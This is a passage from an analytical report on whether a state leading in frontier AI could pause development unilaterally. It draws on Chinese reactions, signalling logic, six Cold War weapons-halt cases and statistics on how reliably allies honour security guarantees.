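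Beijing could still take a pause after an accident as evidence that AI is dangerous, because the US government, which has the best view of the most capable systems, would have found them dangerous enough to give up part of its lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state's willingness to join a pause depends on how much it fears losing control, so evidence of danger could do more to persuade Beijing to join than evidence of American goodwill. A pause that voters forced on their government would be weaker evidence of danger, because voters know no more about unreleased models than Beijing does. It might last longer, though, because the government would find it hard to end.

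Chinese commentary on Amodei's September plan gives some idea of how Beijing sees American restraint. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down".

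An actual pause would answer some of these complaints. Ma predicted that "No company will actually slow down," but he would have to revise this view if the US government stopped them all. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about timing, noting that Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on June 1, called for a global pause on June 4 and released a leading new model on June 9, while expressing only a vague willingness to slow down itself. A national pause would cost every American developer money, so Chinese analysts would find it harder to explain as marketing. The Fudan researchers also believe that no state is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily. If their government agrees, an American pause would surprise it, and it would learn more from the pause than from a move it expected.

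A rival might also refuse to believe that the pause is real. The Fudan researchers warn that companies could announce a slowdown and carry on in private, and they note that eight technology firms agreed in May to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. If Beijing suspected that the work had merely moved there, an American announcement would not reassure it. This gives the state that pauses first a reason to open its data centres to foreign inspectors.

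Even if Beijing could verify a pause, it would still have a complaint about chips. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while advocating restrictions on China's chips, computing power and models (Stan). The first mover has good reason to keep those restrictions, because they lengthen its lead, but Beijing would see a rival that had paused its own development while still holding back China's. Lifland's fallback of trying to slow China down if talks fail might make this worse if Beijing took the pause as the first step in that effort.

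The other complaint is about rank. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A unilateral American pause doesn't do this, since China can keep advancing, but asking China to stop as well raises the problem. If Washington asks while China is still behind, it would seem to be trying to lock in the American lead. Waiting until China catches up would mean giving up that lead before China has given up anything.

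These reactions show what Beijing suspects about American talk of slowing down, but not how it would respond to a real halt. They respond to an essay by an executive whose company kept training models, and state media also write for a domestic audience. Not all the critics reject cooperation. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Qi that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate.

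### Easy or hard to reverse

A government can make its pause more convincing by making it harder to end. It could dismantle its training teams or pass a law requiring a vote of Congress before any restart. But if the vote takes two months, the response window shrinks from 5–7 months to 3–5 months. The delay could be longer if Congress is divided and the evidence of Chinese cheating is secret.

If the president can end the pause with a phone call, the window stays as long as possible, but Beijing has less reason to believe the pause will last. It may suspect that American companies are saving up chips and ideas for a sprint. Lifland's plan, which states an intention to resume development if talks fail, is fairly easy to reverse. That protects the United States and makes the threat to restart more believable, but it weakens the pause as evidence of peaceful aims.

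Congress could soften this conflict by making only an unprovoked restart difficult. The law might let the president resume at once on evidence of a large Chinese training run, and require a vote in all other cases. This would constrain the government without delaying it in the situation it most needs to prepare for. Beijing would then worry that a future president might exaggerate the evidence. Congress could reduce that worry by specifying in advance what evidence counts, or by requiring the president to show it to an outside panel.

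### What the second state could show

Beijing could also send signals before any American pause. If it prefers a joint pause to winning the race, a believable sign of that preference would make Washington more willing to pause.

Suppose China is either a willing partner, which values a joint pause at 4, or an exploiter, which values exploiting the pause at 5. Both value a race at 2. If Washington will stay paused only after a Chinese gesture, a partner gains 2 by making the gesture and an exploiter gains 3, before subtracting what each sacrifices to make it. A gesture that requires the same sacrifice from both can't separate them, because any sacrifice large enough to deter the exploiter would also deter the partner. The gesture has to require a sacrifice of less than 2 from a partner and more than 3 from an exploiter.

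Beijing's updated framework for AI risks fails this test, because a government could publish such a document and carry on racing. The News International says Beijing released the framework "quietly" while rejecting the American plan. A public promise by Xi to stop within, say, 60 days of an American halt would be harder to break. It would also contradict what Chinese advisers now say in public, so Xi would have to overrule them. Still, the promise would be weakest when China was about to take the lead, which is when it would matter most.

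China would give better evidence of its intentions if it declared its largest data centres, admitted inspectors and restricted the fast connections between groups of chips. Only very large sites can train a frontier model within a few months. China would therefore lose some secrecy and flexibility if it meant to cooperate, but the use of its best training sites if it planned to exploit the pause, unless it had others that nobody knew about.

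China could also order its developers to stop training their models on the answers of American ones. The order would set China back much more if it planned to exploit an American pause than if it meant to stop anyway, because much of an exploiter's progress may depend on this copying. Even in the second case, Chinese companies would lose help in improving their products. American companies could check their own records for a drop in suspicious use, without sending inspectors. They couldn't be sure that the copying had stopped, since a determined developer can hide behind foreign accounts and resellers. But China could give the order before the United States had decided whether to pause, and withdraw it if the United States kept racing.

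## What happened when states halted weapons work first

During the Cold War, governments several times stopped or cut back some part of their weapons work before a rival had agreed to do the same. Six of these cases left enough evidence to tell what the first mover gave up, how the rival responded, how soon the first mover found out and what it lost as a result. Three concern nuclear tests, which show designers whether a new weapon works. A state that stops testing keeps its existing weapons but finds it much harder to build better ones, so a test halt is the closest historical equivalent of a pause in frontier AI.

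### The test moratorium of 1958–61

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and the end of 1958, and fear of radioactive fallout spread around the world. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, that the announcement put Washington under great political pressure.

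The United States took five months to respond to the Soviet Union's halt. Scientists from both sides first met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect most tests. On August 22, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries then rushed through final tests in September and October before the joint halt began, so the Soviet Union's solo halt lasted only about half a year.

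American scientists thought a halt would suit the United States. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told Eisenhower in March that the country should be ahead in nearly all sizes of weapon by the end of the year. Bethe added in November that the United States was better placed to keep improving its weapons without tests, because its scientists knew more about what happens inside them when they explode.

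The joint halt lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, while negotiators argued about how to verify a permanent ban. An honest mistake complicated the talks. In January 1959 the Americans announced that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed. The Soviets objected, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared they would see a breach of faith. In fact an Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

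On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. American intelligence agencies judged six days later that the decision had probably come in late July, but that preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months (Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961)). They thought the Soviets had resumed mainly because their military wanted tests, most urgently for missile defences, and because Soviet leaders wanted to look tough in the Berlin crisis. The agencies also thought that those leaders had spent the spring expecting the United States to resume first and take the blame.

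Washington knew at once that the Soviet Union was resuming nuclear tests, because Moscow announced it. President Kennedy ordered a resumption on September 5, and American underground tests began within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion. American atmospheric tests did not resume until the following spring. By then the Soviet Union had conducted more than 50 tests, including two in late October that a chronology published by ICAAD puts at about 30 and 50 megatons. Bethe led a committee that studied the results, and Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* reported that the evidence pointed to "giant" Soviet gains. The United States had lost part of its technical lead, but it was in no immediate danger. The intelligence agencies had thought it very unlikely that the new tests would produce usable weapons within a few months.

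### Kennedy's halt of June 1963

In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). He also announced new talks in Moscow on a test ban. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech, and Khrushchev called it the best by any American president since Roosevelt. The two governments agreed on a crisis hotline on June 20 and a test ban treaty on July 25 (Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*). They and Britain signed the treaty on August 5.

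Kennedy took very little risk. He could resume atmospheric tests as soon as anyone else did, other countries could detect a large explosion in the air, and American laboratories could keep testing underground. He also had reason to expect a good reception. Khrushchev had written to him the previous winter that the time had come "to put an end once and for all to nuclear tests" (quoted in American University's *JFK's AU Speech*, 2013).

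The treaty came so quickly because it banned less than either leader had said he wanted. It left out underground tests, so it required no on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Khrushchev disliked inspections because, he wrote in his memoirs, foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which fits Coe and Vaynman's model. Yet he had rejected even a limited ban until late that spring. Burr and Montford attribute his change of mind to the speech and to secret letters between the leaders, and note that the Cuban missile crisis had made both sides keener to agree. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, also believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China.

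The United States gave up almost nothing by halting atmospheric tests, and the halt ended such testing by both superpowers. But underground tests became routine, and weapons development continued. China and France refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France conducted 50 in the South Pacific.

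### Biological weapons after 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The United States then destroyed its stocks of germs and munitions in front of American and foreign reporters. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to do the opposite. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) places this decision between 1969 and 1971. The decision led to by far the largest biological weapons programme in the world, which used new genetic engineering methods to make bacteria and viruses more useful in war. The Soviet Union was already violating the most important provisions of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, when it signed the treaty in April 1972.

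Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his government considered of little military use, and kept the nuclear weapons that deterred an attack. The halt still exposed the United States to a danger it could not measure, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme. Very few Soviet officials were cleared to know about the programme, and its laboratories looked much like civilian ones. The first scientist to defect from it, Vladimir Pasechnik, did so in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, after it had run for about two decades, that it violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

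According to Zilinskas, Moscow continued its weapons programme after its rival stopped partly because of domestic interests. The programme dated from the 1920s and was doing so badly in the late 1960s that the military command reportedly considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West, and found that the best way to get it was to promise weapons. The general in charge of the programme, Yefim Smirnov, had his own reasons to keep it going.

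Both men could argue that the Americans were still at work. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was continuing its research, and Smirnov probably told his superiors that the Pentagon had moved it to companies and universities. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officials must have known this was false but did not necessarily pass on what they knew. The American halt was public and genuine, but it failed to reassure the Soviet government because the people who interpreted the evidence had much to gain from a threat. The Fudan researchers similarly suspect that a halt in American AI might only move the work to classified networks.

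### The Soviet test halt of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join, but it never did. Fieldhouse and Norris, in *Nuclear explosions*, count 14 American tests in 1986 and no Soviet ones. After the American test of April 10 that year, Moscow said it was free to resume testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt a month later, after the Chernobyl reactor accident, and again in August.

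The United States had information about Soviet nuclear testing. Seismographs recorded most explosions, though the standard networks had missed one very small Soviet test in July 1985. Gorbachev also offered more openness than any Soviet leader before him. He wrote to President Reagan on December 5, 1985, that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined the moratorium, and Time reported that this persuaded Reagan to reconsider his flat refusal to discuss a test ban. In July 1986, American seismologists working with a private environmental group set up three monitoring stations near the main Soviet test site.

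Reagan's government wanted to keep testing, which it considered necessary for a credible deterrent. In a statement of December 19, 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), the White House recalled that the Soviet Union had broken the earlier moratorium in 1961 and concluded that such halts could not be relied on for security. Western officials also doubted that the new Soviet moratorium was much of a sacrifice. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quoted a British newsletter's account of NATO's view that the Soviet Union had already finished the tests it needed for two new missiles.

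By December 1986 the Soviet leadership was weighing what it had gained and lost by halting nuclear tests. A secret memorandum, published as the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), reported 23 American tests during the halt. It warned that continuing without tests "might cause harm to our security", but also described the halt as having great political importance. To preserve that benefit, it proposed waiting for the first American test of 1987, resuming at about the old pace and offering to stop again whenever the United States did. Soviet tests restarted in February 1987, after an 18-month halt.

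Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests won some support in the US Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted by 234 to 155 for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests, on condition that Moscow accepted inspections. The American halt never took effect. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported that the two governments agreed in September 1987 to open full negotiations on testing, by which time the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests since ending its moratorium. They announced this alongside an agreement in principle to ban medium-range missiles, so the moratorium may have had little to do with the decision to negotiate.

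### Gorbachev's troop cuts of December 1988

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 soldiers, about a tenth of the total, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* puts the withdrawal at more than 40 per cent of the Soviet tank divisions there, but only 10 per cent of the troops.

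The cuts Gorbachev announced would still leave the Soviet Union and its allies with more weapons than NATO. The Warsaw Pact would have twice as many tanks in Europe and two and a half times as much artillery, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*. But Western governments feared these forces most, so cutting them should have been good evidence of peaceful aims.

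Gorbachev's speech surprised American officials but did not impress them much. Two weeks earlier, the intelligence agencies had written that Moscow preferred mutual reductions, and that any unilateral cut it claimed might be a reorganisation to make its units fight better. President-elect George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev on the day of the speech that he "would need a little time to review the issues". Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later dismissed the speech as largely rhetorical. The National Security Archive (2018) argues that Washington wasted at least a year in which large nuclear cuts were possible. Nobody can prove that, but the archive's Soviet documents show that Gorbachev was ready to move fast.

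The United States did not use Gorbachev's cuts to gain a military advantage, and the damage to him was mostly domestic. He had hidden the full numbers from the Politburo because he expected the military to object. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev warned him to prepare housing for the officers who would lose their posts, but Gorbachev never fully followed this advice. Growing anger in the armed forces contributed to the attempted coup of August 1991.

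### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

Bush moved first, a month after that coup failed. On September 27, 1991, he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on the battlefield and on ships. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2018) calls the plan "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act regardless of the Soviet response but challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Moscow had only a few hours' notice. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar withdrawals, and Bush and Yeltsin announced further measures within a day of each other in January 1992.

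NTI estimates that Washington and Moscow took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service. Koch writes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time. The promises had no legal force and no means of verification, and it is still hard to tell how fully Russia kept them. Whether it did mattered little to American security at the time, because the United States kept its long-range missiles, submarines and bombers and had little use left for short-range weapons in Europe. Both governments also had reason to worry about who would control such weapons if the Soviet Union fell apart, as it did in December 1991.

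### Why some rivals followed

| Case | What the first mover gave up | What the rival did | How soon the first mover knew | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | All tests | Joined within seven months; Moscow itself ended the joint halt in 1961 | At once | To the United States, part of a technical lead |
| American test halt, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere | Signed a treaty within two months | Within days | Almost none |
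| American biological weapons, 1969 | The whole weapons programme | Secretly expanded its own | About 20 years | A long, hidden danger |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | All tests for 18 months | Kept testing | At once | Delay to new weapons |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | A tenth of the armed forces | Hesitated for a year or more | At once | Anger in the Soviet military |
| American tactical weapons, 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Announced similar cuts in eight days | In eight days, though never with certainty about delivery | Almost none |

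The biological case differs from the others because the work is hard to detect. Instruments can pick up the fallout and shock from an atmospheric nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a laboratory that makes weapons looks like one that makes vaccines. Visibility limits how long a rival can secretly exploit a halt, but it doesn't give the rival a reason to stop too. The United States could see that the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1985 and kept testing anyway, and the Soviet Union openly broke the 1958 moratorium.

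The personality of the rival's leader explains less than one might expect, because the same leaders acted differently as their circumstances changed. Khrushchev broke the testing moratorium in 1961, when he was trying to frighten the West over Berlin. He signed the test ban in 1963, after he had been through the missile crisis and while he was quarrelling with China. Bush hesitated in 1988 and moved first in 1991, and his circumstances had also changed more than he had.

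The explanation that best fits the cases is that rivals also stopped when they valued the halted activity little. Khrushchev could give up atmospheric tests because he could test underground, and by 1991 neither side had much use for tactical weapons. Reagan, by contrast, believed that the American deterrent depended on testing, and the discovery of genetic engineering made biological weapons look more valuable to Soviet planners just as the United States abandoned them. In the notation used earlier, *T*, the value of carrying on while the other side stops, was low for Khrushchev in 1963 and high for Reagan in 1985. Six cases are far too few to be sure, especially since several things changed at once in each.

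The first mover had a secure deterrent every time, so the deterrent can't explain why some rivals followed and others didn't. It does explain why none of the failures was a disaster. The United States could safely go 20 years without knowing about the Soviet germ laboratories because it could still have destroyed the Soviet Union within hours.

### Halts that were safe to begin with

These cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous. Quiet restraint that worked may have left no documents, as Chadefaux suspects, and violations that nobody exposed may have left none either. All the contemporary papers on the Soviet biological programme remain classified, and outsiders know about it only because scientists talked. The table may therefore omit both successes and failures.

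A more serious problem is that a government may stop first only when stopping is safe. Suppose governments consider such a halt 100 times, and in 30 of these cases a rival could do little harm by exploiting it. If they go ahead only in those 30, a historian will find 30 halts and no catastrophe, but could not tell from them what would have happened in the other 70.

Nearly every first mover above gave up little by halting. Kennedy could still test underground, Nixon's generals saw little use for biological weapons, and Gorbachev had more tanks than he needed and may have just finished an important series of tests before his 1985 test halt. The main exception is the length of that halt, which worried his own officials. In terms of the earlier threshold for pausing first, *S* was close to *P*, so these leaders needed very little confidence that their rivals would follow. If a state with seven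 to nine months' lead in AI pauses for a year, it is probably one of the other 70.

This selection also makes the record look worse than it should. A halt that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of peaceful aims, as Kydd's game of costly signals implies, and Western officials used that argument against Gorbachev. A rival might respond better to a halt that clearly required a large sacrifice, but governments have so rarely tried one that there is almost no historical evidence.

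### How far the likeness to AI goes

A test halt and an AI pause both stop improvement but leave existing systems in use and scientists free to save up ideas. The months of preparation at Soviet test sites before September 1961 show how a paused AI programme might prepare to sprint without breaking a promise. The United States lost more time to this preparation than to any secret testing it could prove.

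The move to underground nuclear testing after 1963 has a likely parallel in AI. A first agreement would probably limit very large training runs, because they are the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily see. Developers could then put their effort into better methods and smaller experiments, much as the weapons laboratories continued testing out of sight. Other countries might also carry on, as France and China did, although few have enough chips to matter yet.

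The 1963 treaty worked partly because governments could ban what harmed everyone without giving up what gave them an advantage. Burr and Montford cite an official American estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 Americans. The treaty stopped most of the fallout but let nearly all weapons development continue. With AI, the capability a government fears losing control of is the same one it hopes will put it ahead, so negotiators have no obvious way to ban the harm and keep the advantage.

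Nuclear tests were also separate events that seismologists could count, and they earned no money. An AI pause would have to cover continuous research inside companies with customers and shareholders. That would make the pause more expensive for the first mover and cheating harder to detect, so an AI pause would be more like the biological case than the nuclear ones.

The largest difference between these six cases and an AI pause is how much a rival could gain by continuing. If the Soviet Union had tested in secret throughout the moratorium of 1958–61, it would have had better warheads by the end, but the United States would still have had enough bombers and missiles to destroy it. Unlike warheads, AI systems help their developers build the next ones faster, so a rival that kept going for a year might gain more in its last month than in its first, and could end up with a decisive advantage.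 No first mover in the six cases took that risk. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States took two weeks to resume underground tests and more than half a year to resume atmospheric ones, and it would have been safe if it had taken twice as long.

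## Security guarantees and how often they are honoured

Every first mover in those six cases could still defend itself if its rival cheated. A state that couldn't might ask a stronger one for protection before pausing. Governments have promised each other protection for centuries, and political scientists have counted how often they keep those promises.

### Kinds of promise

Countries that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty asked the nuclear powers for positive guarantees (of help) and negative ones (of restraint), as Knopf recounts in *Security Assurances* (2010). The nuclear powers would not put either in the treaty and instead made separate pledges, often with exceptions.

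Diplomats use the terms "security guarantee" and "assurance" loosely. *"Security Guarantees" for Ukraine* (Kates, Beta and Williams, 2025) finds no accepted definition of a security guarantee, and SCEEUS's *What would security guarantees for Kyiv mean?* notes that experts often reserve "assurance" for a weaker promise.

An alliance is a written agreement in which states promise each other something in case of war, such as military help or only consultation. Many alliances therefore contain guarantees, but some don't. A guarantee can also be one-sided, with the protected state promising nothing in return. In a neutrality treaty, a state promises to stay out of another's war. Under a special kind of neutrality treaty from 1839, Belgium agreed to join no side and five great powers guaranteed its neutrality.

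The wording of a guarantee determines how much the guarantor can avoid doing. Article 5 of the NATO treaty commits members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all and to assist the victim. European Union members owe each other "aid and assistance by all the means in their power", which Kates and colleagues say could mean sanctions or help with cyber defence instead of troops. In its 1954 treaty with Taiwan, the United States promised only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) finds the same formula in almost all American bilateral defence pacts. That formula sets no deadline or scale for the response and doesn't mention force.

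### What makes a guarantee believable

A guarantor is most likely to fight when it would have wanted to even without the guarantee. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) examined every American military conflict since 1948 and found that when the United States fought alongside allies, it usually did so because their interests matched, not because a treaty obliged it to.

The guarantor also needs the means to help, preferably close by. Governments sometimes station a few soldiers in a protected country as a tripwire, on the theory that their deaths in an attack would force the guarantor to respond. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, argue that small forces deter much less than governments assume, and that troops sent to deter an attack should be able to shift the local balance of power on their own. Survey evidence seems to support this. *Testing Tripwire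 Theory Using Survey Experiments* found that hypothetical attacks on American troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly, and more because respondents wanted revenge than because they worried about reputation.

Concern for their reputation may give states less reason to honour security guarantees than their allies hope. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that abandoning one ally doesn't necessarily alarm the others. They may even welcome it if they fear a wider war more than being abandoned themselves.

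Domestic politics can encourage a leader to keep a security guarantee or to break it. A president who breaks a public promise that the legislature approved may lose support at home, but so may one who keeps a promise by sending troops to an unpopular war. A secret promise is the easiest to break, because voters and legislators never agreed to it.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two dangers for a guarantor, where reducing one tends to increase the other. If its support looks weak, the protected state fears abandonment and may look for another protector. Support that looks firm may encourage the protected state to take risks that draw the guarantor into a war.

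American leaders have usually limited the risk of being drawn into an ally's war by keeping treaties vague. Beckley found only five conflicts in 65 years in which an ally appeared to pull the United States into a fight, although it had more than 60 allies. In another seven, the United States broke a commitment, kept an ally from attacking a third party, or both. This record should reassure a guarantor that fears entrapment, but it may worry a state that depends on American protection, because loopholes in the treaties made it possible.

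A rival may also react before the guarantee takes effect. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) shows how a coming alliance can provoke a preventive war, because the rival expects to be weaker once the alliance is in place. In 1990, negotiators persuaded the Soviet Union to accept former East German territory in NATO with concessions that included large loans. If an alliance would shift power too far and too fast, no concession may be big enough. A protector that planned to put its strongest AI systems into a neighbour's defences would therefore have reason to do so gradually and to offer the rival concessions.

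### How often allies keep their promises

The published rates range from about a quarter to three quarters, largely because researchers counted different things.

| Study | Wars | What counts as keeping the promise | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies from 1980 | 1815–1965 | Joining the ally's war | 23% and 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Doing what the treaty required in that war | 74.5% |
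| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, with a minimum number of troops or deaths | 50% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Several definitions, with updated data | About two-thirds |

The 1980 research recorded only whether a state joined its ally's war. A state that stayed out therefore counted as unreliable even if it had promised only to consult its ally, or to help against a different enemy. When India attacked Pakistan in 1971, for instance, the United States owed Pakistan nothing under the Southeast Asian treaty they both belonged to, because its promise there covered only communist aggression, although a separate agreement from 1959 did apply. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read the treaties to see what each state had promised, and the rate at which alliances were honoured rose to 74.5 per cent.

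Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, used much the same approach but covered cases up to 2003. According to Storm, they found that allies kept half of all commitments and 41 per cent of those in defence pacts. Their data contain 59 cases from before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95 per cent, which appears to be for the later period, since it equals six out of 43. If allies kept half of the 102 commitments overall, they must have kept 45 of the 59 earlier ones, or 76 per cent. The two studies therefore agree about the period before 1945, and their overall rates differ only because of the later cases.

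Of the broken promises in those later cases, seven fall under one treaty, the Arab League's, and three others concern the fighting at Bizerte in 1961, when newly independent African states such as Gabon and Chad did not help France against Tunisia. In the most recent estimate, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) also find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances of many states, and attribute it to a small number of closely related cases. Such clustering can't fully explain Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figure, though, because leaving out the Arab League raises it only to about 17 per cent.

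Their definition of help also matters, because it requires a state to send at least 1,000 troops or lose at least 100 in battle. The data therefore count the United States as having broken its promise to Taiwan in 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan and tried to cut off their supplies. The United States escorted supply boats, gave Taiwan's air force missiles that helped it win the air battles, and landed nuclear-capable guns on one of the islands. Taiwan kept the islands. A government looking for a protector would value this kind of help, even though the data count it as a broken promise.

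All five American cases that Storm examined count as violations. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, when the United States had defence commitments to both sides and could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, tried to explain why allies broke a quarter of their promises before 1945. States were more likely to break a promise if their power or policymaking process had changed since they made it. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to do so, which Leeds attributes to breaking a promise harming them less. Nieman and Gibler dispute the finding about democracy. They argue that democracies look reliable mainly because they tend to be in peaceful regions where nobody calls on them to keep their promises, and they find that the difference disappears once they account for this.

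These findings are awkward for a state that wants to be protected during a pause, because the pause is meant to last while power is changing and only a major power could offer much protection.

### Why rivals test the doubtful promises

Attackers prefer victims whose protectors seem unlikely to fight, so counting only wars can understate how reliable security guarantees are. Suppose there are 100 guarantees. Guarantors would honour 80 of them 95 per cent of the time and the other 20 only 30 per cent of the time, an average of 82 per cent. If attackers test two of the firm guarantees and ten of the doubtful ones, guarantors will honour about five of the 12. A historian who counted only the wars would put their reliability at 41 per cent, half the true figure.

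Johnson and Wolford's *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* offers some evidence that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets. Storm calculates that only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested by a war between states, the kind of test Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. NATO isn't among those tested, because its members have invoked Article 5 only once, after the September 11 attacks, which were not a war between states.

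The typical guarantee is therefore probably more reliable than the record suggests. But an untested guarantee may have deterred an attack, or nobody may have wanted to attack. A paused state can't assume that nobody will want to attack. If its rival stands to gain a decisive advantage, the rival may find even a fairly firm guarantee worth testing.

### Four tests

Prussia and Britain were among the powers that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839. Germany, Prussia's successor, invaded on August 4, 1914, because the easiest route into France ran through Belgium. Britain declared war the same day. It also wanted to keep a hostile great power away from the Channel coast, and it would have been less likely to fight for a country that was not on the Channel. Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years.

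In 1938, France had a treaty obligation to help Czechoslovakia if Germany attacked. At Munich that September, France and Britain agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the border region that contained Czechoslovakia's main fortifications. The Czechoslovak government took no part in the talks. Britain and France offered to guarantee the rest of the country, but neither fought when Germany occupied the Czech lands the following March.

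**Poland, 1939.** Britain announced its guarantee to Poland on March 31, and France was already Poland's ally. Both declared war on September 3, two days after Germany invaded. In the statistics this counts as a promise kept. But neither had an army in a position to save Poland, and the French attack on western Germany was small and brief. The Soviet Union invaded from the east on September 17, and organised Polish resistance ended in early October.

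**South Vietnam, 1973–75.** To persuade President Nguyen Van Thieu to accept the Paris peace agreement of January 1973, Nixon promised him in private letters that the United States would respond with force if North Vietnam broke it. Congress had not approved this promise. That summer it banned further American combat in Indochina, and it later cut military aid to South Vietnam. Nixon resigned in August 1974. North Vietnam captured a provincial capital the following January, saw that the United States did not respond, and took Saigon on April 30, 1975. The case fits Leeds's explanation well because the people and institutions making American policy had changed.

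Guarantors went to war in two of the four cases, but their protection failed in all four. A guarantee helps a state that pauses first only if the guarantor keeps it and can prevent the loss. In the earlier example, the first mover needed a 50 per cent chance that its rival would follow, or 20 per cent if some arrangement raised the value of an exploited pause from 0 to 1.5. If effective protection would raise the value that far, the first mover would need a 31 per cent chance with a protector that kept its word 74.5 per cent of the time, and a 47 per cent chance with one that kept it 14 per cent of the time. With a guarantee like Poland's, it would still need 50 per cent.

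### A middle power under a leader's protection

Suppose Japan agreed to train no new frontier models, and the United States kept training them but promised to protect Japan from China. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear umbrella, and its record is mixed. Knopf reviews three statistical studies in which a defence pact with a nuclear power made a state less likely to seek its own nuclear weapons, but the effect was modest and appeared only in some versions of the analysis. Britain and France built nuclear weapons despite having a nuclear ally, while Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes without one.

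The United States could first promise not to exploit its lead over Japan. Exploitation would be hard to define, since American companies would take Japanese customers just by selling a better product. A usable promise would have to name specific acts, such as breaking into Japanese networks or threatening to cut off AI services in a trade dispute. The United States would give up little by making this promise now, but more each year as its lead grew. Knopf also points out a tension between positive and negative guarantees in the nuclear case, and it applies here. To protect Japan, the United States would have to keep powerful AI systems ready for use against an enemy, and those same systems would make its promise of restraint harder to believe.

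A state that promised to defend Japan against AI-enabled attack would have to decide what counts as an attack. The attacker would also be harder to identify if hijacked computers in 40 countries shut down Tokyo's power supply than if tanks crossed a border, so a reluctant guarantor could spend weeks asking for better evidence. If it had promised only to "act", it could then respond with a few sanctions. But NATO's use of Article 5 after September 11 shows that allies can apply an old treaty to a new kind of attack when they want to.

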